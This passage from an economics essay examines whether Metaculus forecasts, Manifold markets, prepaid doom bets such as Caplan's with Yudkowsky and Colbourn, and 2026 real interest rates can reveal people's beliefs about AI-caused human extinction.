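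lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, asked a question that is harder to reconcile with jzima's. In October 2025 its 76 forecasters gave 2%, when the forecast for extinction from any cause was 1%. Both can be right only if a remnant of fewer than 5,000 people would have at least an even chance of lasting until 2100. That is optimistic, since *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a median estimate of 4,169 individuals for the smallest population of a species that can survive in the wild. The survival effect doesn't explain the gap, because a few thousand survivors would be very unlikely to run Metaculus, and forecasters on both questions have the same reason to bid low. Different people answered the two questions, which is probably explanation enough.

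### Two markets on the same event

Two markets on Manifold come closest to an experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone, created one on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. It closes in 2027 without an answer, and traders get their mana back. Before then, anyone who buys Yes shares can sell them at a profit if the price rises, so a pessimist can gain while still alive. Martin Randall created a nearly identical market that closes in the ordinary way. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found Yudkowsky's market at 13% and Randall's at 5%.

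The difference is in the direction that the survival effect predicts, but it is smaller than predicted. If traders in both markets had the same beliefs and the survival effect caused the whole gap, the payment ratio in Randall's market would be about 0.35. For extinction, both the ratio and the price should be zero, so something else must be keeping the price in Randall's market above zero, at 5%.

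The 13% in Yudkowsky's market is an imperfect measure of belief too, because traders are betting on what later traders will pay, and no outcome will show who was right. The market may also attract people who already agree with him. The post notes that they could be better informed than other traders, which might make the higher number more accurate, but no one can tell from the prices whether it is.

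The same post gives prices for markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150, all between 12% and 13%. It suggests that traders see little danger after 2060. They may also have one general number for doom and use it for every date. Scrooge McDuck, who runs Manifold markets on smaller AI disasters, says in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on *AI doom markets*, Kendiukhov's list of such markets, called them mana-weighted polls, because people with more mana have more influence on the result.

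### Locked-up money and other rival explanations

A No share in Dillard's market costs 86 mana and pays 100 in 2100 if AI has not wiped out humanity by then. The gain is 16% over more than 70 years, or about 0.2% a year. A trader who is sure the true risk is below 1% has better uses for the mana, so the price can stay at 14% even if most people on the site think that is absurdly high.

Investing the stakes doesn't help much. *Mantic Monday*, a column on Astral Codex Ten, considers a trader whose stake grows at 5% a year for a century, which multiplies it by 131. Correcting a 5% error in a market's price raises that to 138. Finding investments that grow at 6% would raise it to 339, so a trader seeking profit would look for better investments instead of correcting the price.

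The survival effect pushes extinction prices down. Locked-up money also makes them unreliable, because prices stay wherever enthusiasts set them. When the true probability is small, such a price has far more room to be too high than too low, so Manifold's 14% could easily be too high.

Manifold has at times reduced the problem of locked-up mana by automatically giving traders interest-free loans against their bets. A trader can then hold a No share for decades and still use the borrowed mana elsewhere. If locked-up mana keeps extinction prices high, those prices should fall when loans are generous and rise when loans are withdrawn. Loans don't make a Yes share pay out after extinction, but a trader who expects extinction also expects not to repay the loan.

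Metaculus has no currency, so forecasters don't lock up money there, but they have little to gain from precision. On an ordinary question, someone who believes the probability is 1% gains less than half a point on average by entering 1% instead of 2%, while the median baseline score on the site is 17. Few people will spend long deciding between the two, so many of the small numbers they enter are probably careless, with no obvious bias in either direction.

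Finally, some people bet to be noticed or to make a point. Dillard's extinction market has attracted about three times as many traders as his market on the 2026 NBA champion, which pays out decades sooner. The magazine Asterisk (2026) analysed thousands of markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that markets with more trading were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days. It suggests that entertaining subjects may attract less-informed traders at first, and that experts take time to join. In an extinction market, experts who think the price is too low have no financial reason to trade.

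The four distortions should leave different patterns:

| Distortion | On Metaculus | On Manifold | On distant questions that people will survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival effect | Forecasts near 0.1% | Prices near zero | None |
| Locked-up money | None | Errors persist, and small risks look too large | Same as for extinction |
| Little reward for precision | Careless small numbers | Little trading at very low prices | Same as for extinction |
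| Betting for attention | Either direction | Probably upwards | Weaker on dull subjects |

Neither site shows the pattern in the first row, so the survival effect doesn't determine the forecasts by itself, though it might still lower them. Metaculus's 1% could be what its forecasters believe, or their honest median could be 3%, with some of them reporting less than they believe. The published median would be the same in both cases.

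Based on the last column, we can compare extinction with a catastrophe that would leave some forecasters alive to collect their rewards. In November 2025, 413 Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100, far above the 1% for extinction. The survival effect would produce such a gap, but so would the real difference in likelihood, since a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. We therefore can't use the gap to measure how much forecasters shade their extinction forecasts.

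### A test that would isolate the survival effect

An experimenter could ask two randomly chosen groups the same extinction question, telling one that its forecasts will be scored and the other that they won't. People may think harder when they expect a score, so both groups should also forecast something that would leave most people alive, such as the 10% fall in population. If scoring lowered the average extinction forecast from, say, 5% to 2% but left the other forecast at 35%, that would be good evidence of the survival effect. If both forecasts changed by a similar proportion, greater effort would be the more natural explanation. Keeping the forecasts private would rule out attention-seeking, and using no stakes would rule out the effect of locked-up money.

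It is hard to choose a date for the extinction question. If the date is 2100, participants have little reason to understate their forecasts, because almost none of them will be alive to benefit from their points. If the date is five years away, they do have a reason, but most people's honest forecast is already so low that understating it would be hard to detect. Recruiting people who think near-term extinction is fairly likely would help, since they have the most to gain by understating it. The experimenter could also vary the prize. Under the formula, the best report is the same for a large prize as for a small one, but honest forecasters give up more expected reward when the prize is larger. If people are trading honesty against reward, their extinction forecasts should therefore fall as the prize grows.

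No published experiment of this kind seems to exist. The two Manifold markets come closest, but their traders chose which one to join. A proper test would also need a large sample, since the forecast on will_aldred's question moved several points in about a year with no change in how Metaculus would score it.

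## Bets that pay the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, says that betting on the end of the world is easy because the optimist can pay first. If the world is still here on an agreed date, the pessimist repays more than she received. If it isn't, she has had the money to spend in the meantime.

A prepaid bet avoids the problem that made the earlier repairs fail, because it requires no payment after extinction. The pessimist already has her money, and the remaining payment is due only if people and banks still exist. The two sides can make both payments by bank transfer, without an exchange.

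### From a blog post to real money

Garett Jones of George Mason University described an early version of such a bet on the economics website Econlib in 2012 and called it "uninsurance". The seller of uninsurance collects money at once and pays only if things turn out fine, whereas an insurance buyer pays premiums first and collects after a disaster. Jones imagined a person who is sure that US government bonds will be worthless in twelve years. She takes $1 now and promises to repay $2 if she is wrong, or perhaps $4 if she can't offer collateral. Jones thought her main obstacle would be her own trustworthiness.

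Yudkowsky had already proposed a similar bet with gold. Someone who expected gold to become worthless in 2020 would receive an ounce a year until then from someone who expected it to keep its value until 2030. If gold still had value after 2020, the first person would pay back two ounces a year for a decade.

In January 2017 Yudkowsky made a simpler bet with Caplan, who paid him $100. Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Some terms could never affect a payment, such as the one under which Caplan wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI they control. Under the clause that matters, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

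Vasco Grilo made a much larger bet in 2024 to increase his donations to animal welfare, and described it in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028, so the bet technically depends on the survival of one family.

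Caplan (2026) announced his own bet with Colbourn on 21 April. He paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan considers this much better than his first such bet because he would double his money in less than four years.

### The break-even belief

Suppose the pessimist receives X now and owes kX, in today's money, after T years. Let p be her probability that the world will have ended by then. The letter r stood for a report in earlier formulas, but here it is the real interest rate, meaning the rate above inflation at which she would trade money now for money later. The debt costs her kX/(1 + r)^T in present terms, and she expects to pay it with probability 1 − p. Compared with doing nothing, the bet is worth taking if

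X > (1 − p)·kX / (1 + r)^T, or p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / k.

The stake X drops out, so the threshold is the same for any sum that is small compared with her wealth.

In the 2017 bet, k is 2 and T is 13. At a real interest rate of 2%, $1 grows to $1.29 over 13 years, so the threshold is 1 − 1.29/2, or 35%. At 5.5%, $1 grows to about $2 and the threshold is roughly zero, so someone willing to borrow at that rate would have accepted the bet without any fear of AI. Caplan described the bet as primarily one on real interest rates staying below 5.5%.

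| Bet | Years | Real return to the optimist | Break-even belief at r = 2% | Break-even belief at r = 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, $100 against $200 | 13 | 5.5% a year | 35% | about 0% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, €10,000 against €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% a year | 46% | 39% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, $250 against $500 | 3.7 | 21% a year | 46% | 39% |

Accepting one of the shorter bets need not mean that someone expects the world to end, because 21% is close to what American credit cards charge, and many people borrow at that rate without any such fear. The shorter bets would be much more informative than the longer ones if everyone could borrow at ordinary interest rates, since only a frightened person would then accept them.

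Longer odds make interest matter less. A reader of Caplan's 2017 announcement said that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return he would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI that did not share human values and the world survived it. If the debt fell due after 20 years and the interest rate was 2%, Yudkowsky would break even if he saw a 1.5% chance of having to pay. At a rate of 5.5%, the break-even chance would be 2.9%. By accepting, he implied that such an AI would probably never arrive or that almost nobody would survive it, and his other writing strongly suggests he meant the second. With only $10 involved, though, he may not have considered the odds carefully.

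Accepting one offer gives only a lower limit on p. The payer can get an exact figure by making both payments depend on the forecaster's report. For example, if we ignore interest, a forecaster who reports a probability x could receive 100(x − x²/2) dollars now and owe 100x dollars if the world survives. Her expected gain is 100(px − x²/2), which is highest at x = p. If she believes 20%, an honest report gets her $18 now and an 80% chance of owing $20, for an expected gain of $2. Reporting 10% or 30% would gain her $1.50 on average, and reporting 50% would lose her $2.50.

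So prepayment can make honest reporting the best strategy even when nobody can pay anything after the event, which none of the earlier repairs could do. This is the best argument for Caplan's view. The payer does have to know r, the forecaster's interest rate, because the debt must grow at that rate. Suppose he sets the debt to grow at 2% for 13 years, but she would be willing to borrow at 5.5%. Her best report is then 48% if she believes the chance of extinction is 20%, and 36% if she believes it is zero.

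### What the optimist is betting on

The optimist's side of the bet is little evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is. If the world ended, he would lose his money whether he had made the bet or kept it in an index fund, so his probability of extinction affects both options equally and cancels out. Caplan said he would have given Yudkowsky the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect his winnings whatever the cause was.

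What matters to him is the chance, d, that the pessimist repays if the world survives. The bet beats the fund if

d > (1 + r)^T / k,

which at 2% means a 65% chance of repayment in the 2017 bet and 54% in the 2026 one. Grilo did this calculation before paying. He assumed that shares would earn him 5% a year after inflation, found that he needed 60% of the money back, and expected about 90% of the bet's potential benefit. Somebody who put extinction at 40% but had money to invest could sensibly have taken his side. The optimist's belief about extinction counts only if he would otherwise have spent the money on himself before the end.

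Several readers of Caplan's announcement thought repayment was the weak point. One thought it mattered less whether the world would end than whether both parties would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was tied to his views about AI. The problem applies to any such bet, because a person who is sure the world will end next year has no reason to keep any money for the year after. A commenter on *[link] Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong discussion of Jones's post, concluded that a person's belief in imminent doom is evidence against lending them money.

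The optimist can charge more to cover the risk. Jones's $4 is the right price if borrowers without collateral repay half the time, since half of $4 is the $2 he would ask from a safe borrower. But an honest borrower, who intends to repay in full, will accept a price of $4 only if p is above 68%, compared with 37% for a price of $2 (both at 2% interest). A borrower who doesn't intend to repay will accept any price, whatever they believe. Raising the price therefore drives away the honest, moderately worried people whose opinions are most worth having.

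### Collateral and grace periods

Collateral protects the optimist against default, but it leaves the pessimist with nothing to gain from being right. Yudkowsky would have needed to set aside $155 in 2017, earning 2% a year, to be certain of having $200 in 2030. After receiving Caplan's $100, he would have had $55 less to spend before the end of the world, and he would also have lost money if the world survived.

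A house is a partial exception. When a commenter on *[link] Betting on bad futures* objected that the pessimist might as well sell her collateral and skip the bet, another replied that she can borrow against a house and still live in it. That is fair, but it only helps people who own property, and it requires a contract that courts will enforce. Colbourn considered pledging a house and heard that his contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. He also looked at escrow, which ties up the cash with a third party, and at software that locks up cryptocurrency, which would have required far more cryptocurrency than he owed in case its price fell. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums involved.

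Another proposal is to give the pessimist an extra year to pay after the bet resolves. She can then spend all her money and, if the world doesn't end, earn back what she owes during that year. This makes the bet more useful to her because she doesn't have to keep a reserve.

An extra year to pay lowers the break-even belief only slightly, from 46% to 45% in the 2026 bet at 2% interest. But p is now the pessimist's probability that the world will end before the payment is due, because extinction during the extra year would cancel her debt even though she has already lost the bet. The optimist is lending to someone who may have no savings, with only her future wages as security. That is tolerable for $500, but €20,000 is a lot to repay from one year's earnings, especially if AI has by then made it harder to earn a living.

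### Borrowing from a bank instead

The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan. Borrowers wouldn't have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* makes the same point with a bet of $100 now against $200 in ten years. This is a loan at 7.18% a year with nothing due until the ten years are up. Banks already sell a similar product, called a balloon loan.

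The break-even formula compares the bet with doing nothing, but a pessimist could also take a bank loan at 2% above inflation. Both debts disappear if the world ends. If it survives, a person who borrowed $100 in 2017 owes the bank $129 in 2030, while a person who took Caplan's bet owes $200. The loan is better whether she thinks the risk is 1% or 99%. Spending $100 of her own savings is also better than the bet, since that money would have grown to only $129. A pessimist should therefore take a prepaid bet only when she has run out of cheaper ways to get money, and her decision then depends on her credit rather than her beliefs.

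Robin Hanson had made this objection to Yudkowsky's gold proposal, saying that such bets would only reveal interest rates. A commenter on *[link] Betting on bad futures* called his objection "a bit knockdown". Kadane's trader, who had already bought all the shares she wanted, had the same problem. Once people have adjusted their finances to their beliefs, an observer mostly learns from a new offer what their other options were.

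Few banks will lend a large sum for thirteen years without security or instalments. According to iter.ca, most balloon loans are mortgages, and fewer banks have offered them since the 2008 financial crisis. A person with no house, savings or cheap credit can't use the alternatives, so the formula works again for her, but she is also the least likely to be able to repay.

Caplan replies that AI doomers who took their view seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy the time left, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. Whether he is right depends on how much they could gain by borrowing.

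### How much the money is worth before the end

A woman who can spend $40,000 a year for the next forty years thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years. If the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to what she spends, and she can move money between years without paying interest, her best plan is to spend about $71,000 a year for five years and, if she survives, $36,000 a year afterwards. This would change her life a lot, but it improves her prospects only as much as spending 3.7% more every year would. If she had to repay $2 later for each $1 she borrowed now, as in the real bets, she shouldn't borrow at all, because when money otherwise earns no interest, a bet on those terms only breaks even at a 50% chance that everyone will die.

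A person can take extinction very seriously and still have little reason to go into debt. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong essay, adds that people with a fatal diagnosis change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. If people who know they are dying mostly carry on as before, AI researchers' pension contributions are weak evidence that they don't mean what they say about extinction. The essay also points out that a pessimist can be right about the danger but wrong about the date, in which case she has to pay the bet before the catastrophe kills her.

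One of its readers recommended planning for survival even when it is unlikely. If there is a 95% chance that the universe will disappear overnight, a person should prepare for the other 5%, when she will want her retirement savings. That goes too far if the end is years away, because those years also have value. But a prepaid bet does leave the pessimist poorer in the only future she can still plan for.

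Some people would accept a prepaid bet for reasons unrelated to extinction. An old man who doesn't care about his heirs may gladly take $100 that he will probably never have to repay. Under the terms of the 2017 bet, at 2% interest, anyone who gave himself less than a 65% chance of living to 2030 would expect to profit. Yudkowsky's terms pass the debt to his main heir if that person inherits more than $200, which protects Caplan but doesn't change the incentive for a bettor who is indifferent to his heirs.

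### A doomsday with a fixed date

The best evidence that choices between money now and money later can reveal a belief in the end of the world comes from a study of a prophecy's followers. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster, predicted that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011. In the two weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered his followers $5 immediately or a larger sum in four weeks (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012). They made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but don't claim to know the date.

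Each participant named the smallest later payment they would accept in place of the $5. The researchers then flipped coins to decide whether the choice would count, and if it did, they drew a ball marked with an amount between $1 and $500. Anyone whose minimum was at or below that amount got a postdated cheque for it, and everyone else got $5. Naming a false minimum therefore couldn't help a participant and could leave them with the option they liked less.

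The median Adventist wanted $7. Of the 23 followers of Camping, one wanted $200 and the others wanted at least $500, the top of the scale. If they minded waiting as much as the median Adventist did, a follower who gave the world a probability s of surviving should have asked for 7/s dollars, so a minimum of $500 or more implies that s is at most 1.4%. The answers were about the same whether the choice had a 6% or a 50% chance of counting, so these followers really did believe the world was about to end. Press reports at the time also described followers emptying their bank accounts and closing their businesses, so near-certainty about a near date does seem to produce the behaviour that Caplan looks for.

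The design also avoids most of the problems with prepaid bets. The believers gave up a future payment instead of promising to make one, so nobody had to trust them to repay. They chose in private, so they had no audience to impress. The Adventists' choices showed how much extra people wanted just for waiting or for trusting a stranger's cheque.

This method would be much harder to use for AI. The Adventists wanted 40% more to wait four weeks, and their answers varied widely, with a mean of about $20 and a median of $7. That variation hardly matters when believers ask for seventy times as much as everyone else. But someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within a decade should ask for only 11% more to wait those ten years than a similar person who sees none. That is equivalent to adding about one percentage point to the annual interest rate, and researchers rarely know anyone's personal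 interest rate that precisely. They would need many participants, or people who expect the end very soon.

### Belief or publicity

A prepaid bet puts a lower limit on the pessimist's belief only if she intends to repay, has no cheaper source of money, and wants nothing from the bet except the money. Nobody who has made one of these bets seems to meet all three conditions.

Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on Caplan's post that his own bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part". He had recently lost two bets of several thousand dollars each while Caplan kept winning, so he had asked to bet on the world's destruction in the hope that the pattern would continue. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 35% in the table as a limit on his belief.

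Colbourn has said he thinks extinction is likely, and once put the chance at about 60%. His bet with Grilo adds little information about how strongly he believes this. He expected his investments to more than double by the end of 2027 if the world survived, so by his own reckoning he would break even on the bet even if he thought the chance of extinction was zero. Banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income, but he already had a loan secured on cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, roughly half of what the bet would cost him. He wanted the money for PauseAI immediately and wanted people to see that he was serious. He would have preferred an opponent who thought the whole danger was nonsense.

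The bets are more useful as public signals, provided they cost the pessimist money. If the world survives, the 2017 bet costs the pessimist $71 more than a loan at 2% would, and the 2026 bet costs $231 more. One of Caplan's readers mocked the idea of using such small sums to prove sincerity about the most important issues of the day. The extra cost of Colbourn's bet with Grilo is about €9,200, which most people would notice. That bet is good evidence that Colbourn is sincere, but he might have made it whether he thought the risk was 30% or 90%.

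## Whether financial markets already price the end of the world

Some economists argue that prices in financial markets, where nearly everyone who saves takes part, already reflect what investors believe about catastrophe. One argument is that interest rates should rise when people stop saving for a future they don't expect to see. Another concerns put options, contracts that pay when share prices fall. The economist Tyler Cowen says that people who fear an AI catastrophe should be buying them, and he suspects that those who don't aren't really so afraid.

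### How fear of extinction raises interest rates

A person who buys a government bond gives up money today to get more back later. If she expects humanity to die out before the bond matures, she would rather spend the money now. Her choice makes sense even though nobody will pay her after the extinction, so it avoids the problem that makes an extinction share worthless. If fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, based an argument on this in a forum post using data up to the end of 2022.

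The size of the increase follows from the saver's decision. Suppose she is considering lending one more dollar for T years at a real interest rate r, so that she gets back e^(rT) dollars. Three things make that sum worth less to her today:

- She is impatient, and values money less by a fraction ρ for each year she has to wait.
- Humanity may die out. If the yearly risk is δ, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT).
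- She will probably be richer. If her spending grows at a rate g, and each extra 1% of spending lowers the value of another dollar by about γ%, the dollar loses value at a rate γg.

She goes on lending until the last dollar lent is worth exactly as much to her as a dollar spent today:

e^(rT) · e^(−ρT) · e^(−δT) · e^(−γgT) = 1, which gives r = ρ + δ + γg.

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, though they usually include the risk of death in ρ. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody fears extinction, the real interest rate is 3%.

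If the chance of extinction over ten years is 10%, solving e^(−10δ) = 0.9 gives a δ of 1.05% a year, so the ten-year rate rises from 3% to about 4%. If the danger then passes, a thirty-year lender also has a 90% chance of surviving to collect, so the thirty-year rate rises by only a third as much.

| Chance of extinction within ten years, with no danger afterwards | Added to the ten-year rate | Added to the thirty-year rate |
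|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors generally put the chance of the world ending at 50%, they would demand about 10% a year above inflation to lend for ten years. Chow and colleagues found no real interest rate above 5% in their data.

### Whether people who expect to die save less

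Chow and colleagues have good evidence that expected growth raises interest rates, but only indirect evidence about how the risk of death affects them. They compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada with later economic growth, and found that higher yields tended to come before faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. Because the periods overlap and the four economies move together, the charts contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. Their later paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, confirms the link between expected growth and interest rates in two ways. It uses surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries, and it uses news about valuable patents as a source of changes in growth expectations that interest rates didn't cause.

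The evidence about death comes from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi, people there began to live longer, save more and spend more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them how long they were likely to live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

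These people expected to die while the rest of the economy carried on. Chow and colleagues searched for studies of interest rates under a threat to everyone and found essentially none. A few papers report that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, and another reports that during the Cuban missile crisis, shares did worse if the company was headquartered in a likely target city. The economists consider all this work severely limited for their purpose, and a nuclear war would still have left survivors.

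Someone who expects to survive a disaster has a reason to save for it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster within ten years, after which an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to her as it normally is. On average, a dollar in ten years' time is then worth 20% more to her than if there were no danger (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2). She would accept an interest rate 1.8 percentage points lower, whereas the same chance of extinction would make her demand a rate one point higher. She would also demand one point more if she expected the disaster to be a takeover after which all bonds were cancelled, because her savings would then be useless even if she survived. Growing fear of an AI takeover could therefore move rates in either direction, depending on whether people expect to survive it and keep their property.

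### Interest rates in late 2026

At the end of 2022, ten-year and thirty-year real yields in the US were both 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They added that if investors were wrong, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone.

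Real yields have risen a good deal since then, mostly in 2026. *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (Convextrade, 2026) shows the ten-year yield as low as 1.72% on 27 February. *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it reached 2.92% on 16 November, and *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) gives 2.95% for early December.

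Convextrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) shows thirty-year real yields between 2.43% and 2.78% from January to May. The ordinary thirty-year yield, which includes expected inflation, was 5.295% on 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). That was 0.66 percentage points above its February low. If expected inflation did not change between February and late November, the thirty-year real yield in late November was about 3.1%.

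Anyone who followed the economists' advice to bet on rising rates has probably made money, but not necessarily for the reasons the economists gave. The ten-year real yield has risen 1.23 points since February. If the whole rise came from fear of extinction, investors who saw no danger in February would now put the chance of extinction by late 2036 at about 12%. The same rise could instead come entirely from hopes of growth, in which case, if γ is 1, investors would expect annual growth over the next decade to be 1.23 points higher than they expected in February.

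Financial commentators have offered several other explanations. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that the rise in ten-year yields is mostly a rise in real rates, so expected inflation can't account for much of it. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, thinks traders have become more confident about growth. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, points to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. ING strategists attribute about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of 1.23 points is about a quarter of a point, which would imply only a 2.4% chance of extinction by 2036 even if all of it reflected fear of extinction.

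AI shares fell sharply in early November because investors worried about stricter regulation and slower permits for data centres. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) notes that long-term yields hardly moved, and concludes that government deficits, rather than AI companies' borrowing, are keeping them high. The stable yields are also evidence against a large effect from extinction risk, because stricter regulation should make both rapid growth and an AI catastrophe less likely, and either change should have lowered yields.

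### Separating extinction from growth

It is hard to isolate the fear of extinction by subtracting γg from the real interest rate, with g taken from forecasters' growth expectations, because nobody knows γ precisely. Economists usually assume values from 0.5 to 5, according to the later paper by Chow and colleagues. Growth of 2% could therefore account for 1 to 10 percentage points of the real interest rate, while a 10% chance of extinction within ten years adds only one.

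The method still fails if γ is fixed at 1. With growth of 2% and ρ at 1%, the rule gives a yield of 3% without any extinction risk. That is almost exactly the yield in December 2026, so the implied chance of extinction is close to zero. By the same calculation, the 1.6% yield at the end of 2022 would imply a negative chance of extinction.

Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates, because people who might turn out poor save more as a precaution. In the later paper's formula, if γ is 2 and annual growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, precautionary saving lowers the real rate by 2 percentage points. Transformative AI could easily make growth that uncertain.

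Economists disagree about whether the prospect of transformative AI raises interest rates. Maresca (2025) modelled households that compete to build up wealth before the technology arrives, and found that this competition could raise rates well before any breakthrough. In a more recent paper by the same economist, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

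The effect of extinction risk on interest rates is less disputed than the effect of growth. Chow and colleagues reviewed several families of economic models, and a higher risk of death raised real rates in all of them. The effect of growth depends on what people will be able to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing, and Chow and colleagues describe a case where this matters. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, people who have grown richer may value an extra dollar as much as poorer people do now, and growth would then leave rates unchanged. Extinction risk would be easier to detect from rates in that case, but an observer would first have to know that growth was having no effect.

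Share prices are an unreliable guide to whether investors expect extinction or growth, because either expectation can lower them. Growth increases profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits, and Chow and colleagues show that the higher rate can outweigh the higher profits.

Comparing short and long bonds is somewhat more promising. A danger confined to the next ten years should raise the ten-year rate three times as much as the thirty-year rate. Between late February and mid-to-late November, the ten-year real yield rose by about 1.2 percentage points and the nominal thirty-year yield by 0.66. The larger rise in the ten-year yield is consistent with such a danger, but anything investors expect to be temporary, such as a building boom or tight monetary policy, would also affect the ten-year rate more.

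### Who would correct the price

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to the interest-rate argument. Traders normally correct a wrong price because they make money when events prove them right, such as when a recession they predicted arrives. Like the buyer of an extinction share, a trader who bets against bonds because he expects everyone to die in five years can profit only if other people become frightened first. If he is wrong, he may lose his job. On this view, bond prices reflect only whether traders expect other people to become frightened within the next few years.

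The usual answer is that interest rates can move without a trader moving them. The saver in the derivation above lent less because she wanted to spend her money while she could, not because she hoped to profit from anyone's change of mind. If most savers do the same, rates go up.

In theory this is right, but each saver has very little reason to act on it. Suppose the woman from the discussion of prepaid bets, who can spend $40,000 a year for forty years, thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will die in ten years. On the same assumptions as before, her best plan is to spend about $43,200 a year for the next ten years and $38,900 a year after that. The benefit to her, compared with ignoring the danger, is equivalent to an extra $43 a year. Hardly anyone would rearrange a pension for that, yet the interest rate rises by a full point only if savers in general respond.

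Professional investors normally make up for this sort of neglect. Chow and colleagues rely on this, arguing that even if households were completely short-sighted, rates would rise as long as investors in financial markets foresaw the danger. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest here, because professionals need to be paid for their foresight. Many long-dated bonds also belong to pension funds and insurers, whose managers can't spend the money on themselves before the end.

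A frightened minority would have little effect on asset prices in any case. As Chow and colleagues say in answering a different objection, prices reflect something like a wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs. If people with 2% of all wealth put the chance of extinction within ten years at 50%, and everyone else puts it at zero, the average is 1%. That adds 0.1 percentage points to the ten-year rate, less than the yield moved in the second week of November. Real rates near 3% are therefore good evidence that rich people and institutions don't expect imminent extinction, but almost no evidence about whether a small group of worried specialists is right.

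### Cowen's case for buying puts

A trader who expects extinction can still make money if fear spreads early enough. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays only in a crash. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, posted on Marginal Revolution in August 2026, Cowen suggests that worried people spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keep the rest of their money in shares. He writes that many bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include periods of great worry in which the owner could cash in "well before everyone dies."

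Cowen was replying to the science writer Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea. Chivers also sees some chance that AI will kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless. His argument is sound for those two outcomes, but Cowen's puts are meant for a third, in which markets crash and people live long enough to spend their winnings.

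In September, Yglesias (2026) came closer to Chivers's view in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* He says the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic. They have told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend call options, which pay if the market soars. These people believe AI will transform the economy and has some chance of causing human extinction, but the first belief matters more to an investor. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for them that their view is not easier to distinguish from optimism about AI. He thinks that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

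Investors can buy puts without fearing extinction, which weakens Cowen's inference from what people buy. When AI shares fell in the autumn, investors bought puts and insurance against corporate defaults to protect their gains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*. Those buyers may have thought AI companies were overpriced, without having any opinion about extinction. An observer who took put purchases as a sign that people fear AI would wrongly include people who doubt its power.

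In his second post, *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* on Marginal Revolution, Cowen answers further objections, several of which he attributes to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. One is that it is hard to know which shares to bet against, or when. Cowen replies that a danger to everybody should affect more than a few companies. He also says that people who see the evidence mounting should buy some puts even if they are unsure of the timing, and that they don't need ten-year contracts.

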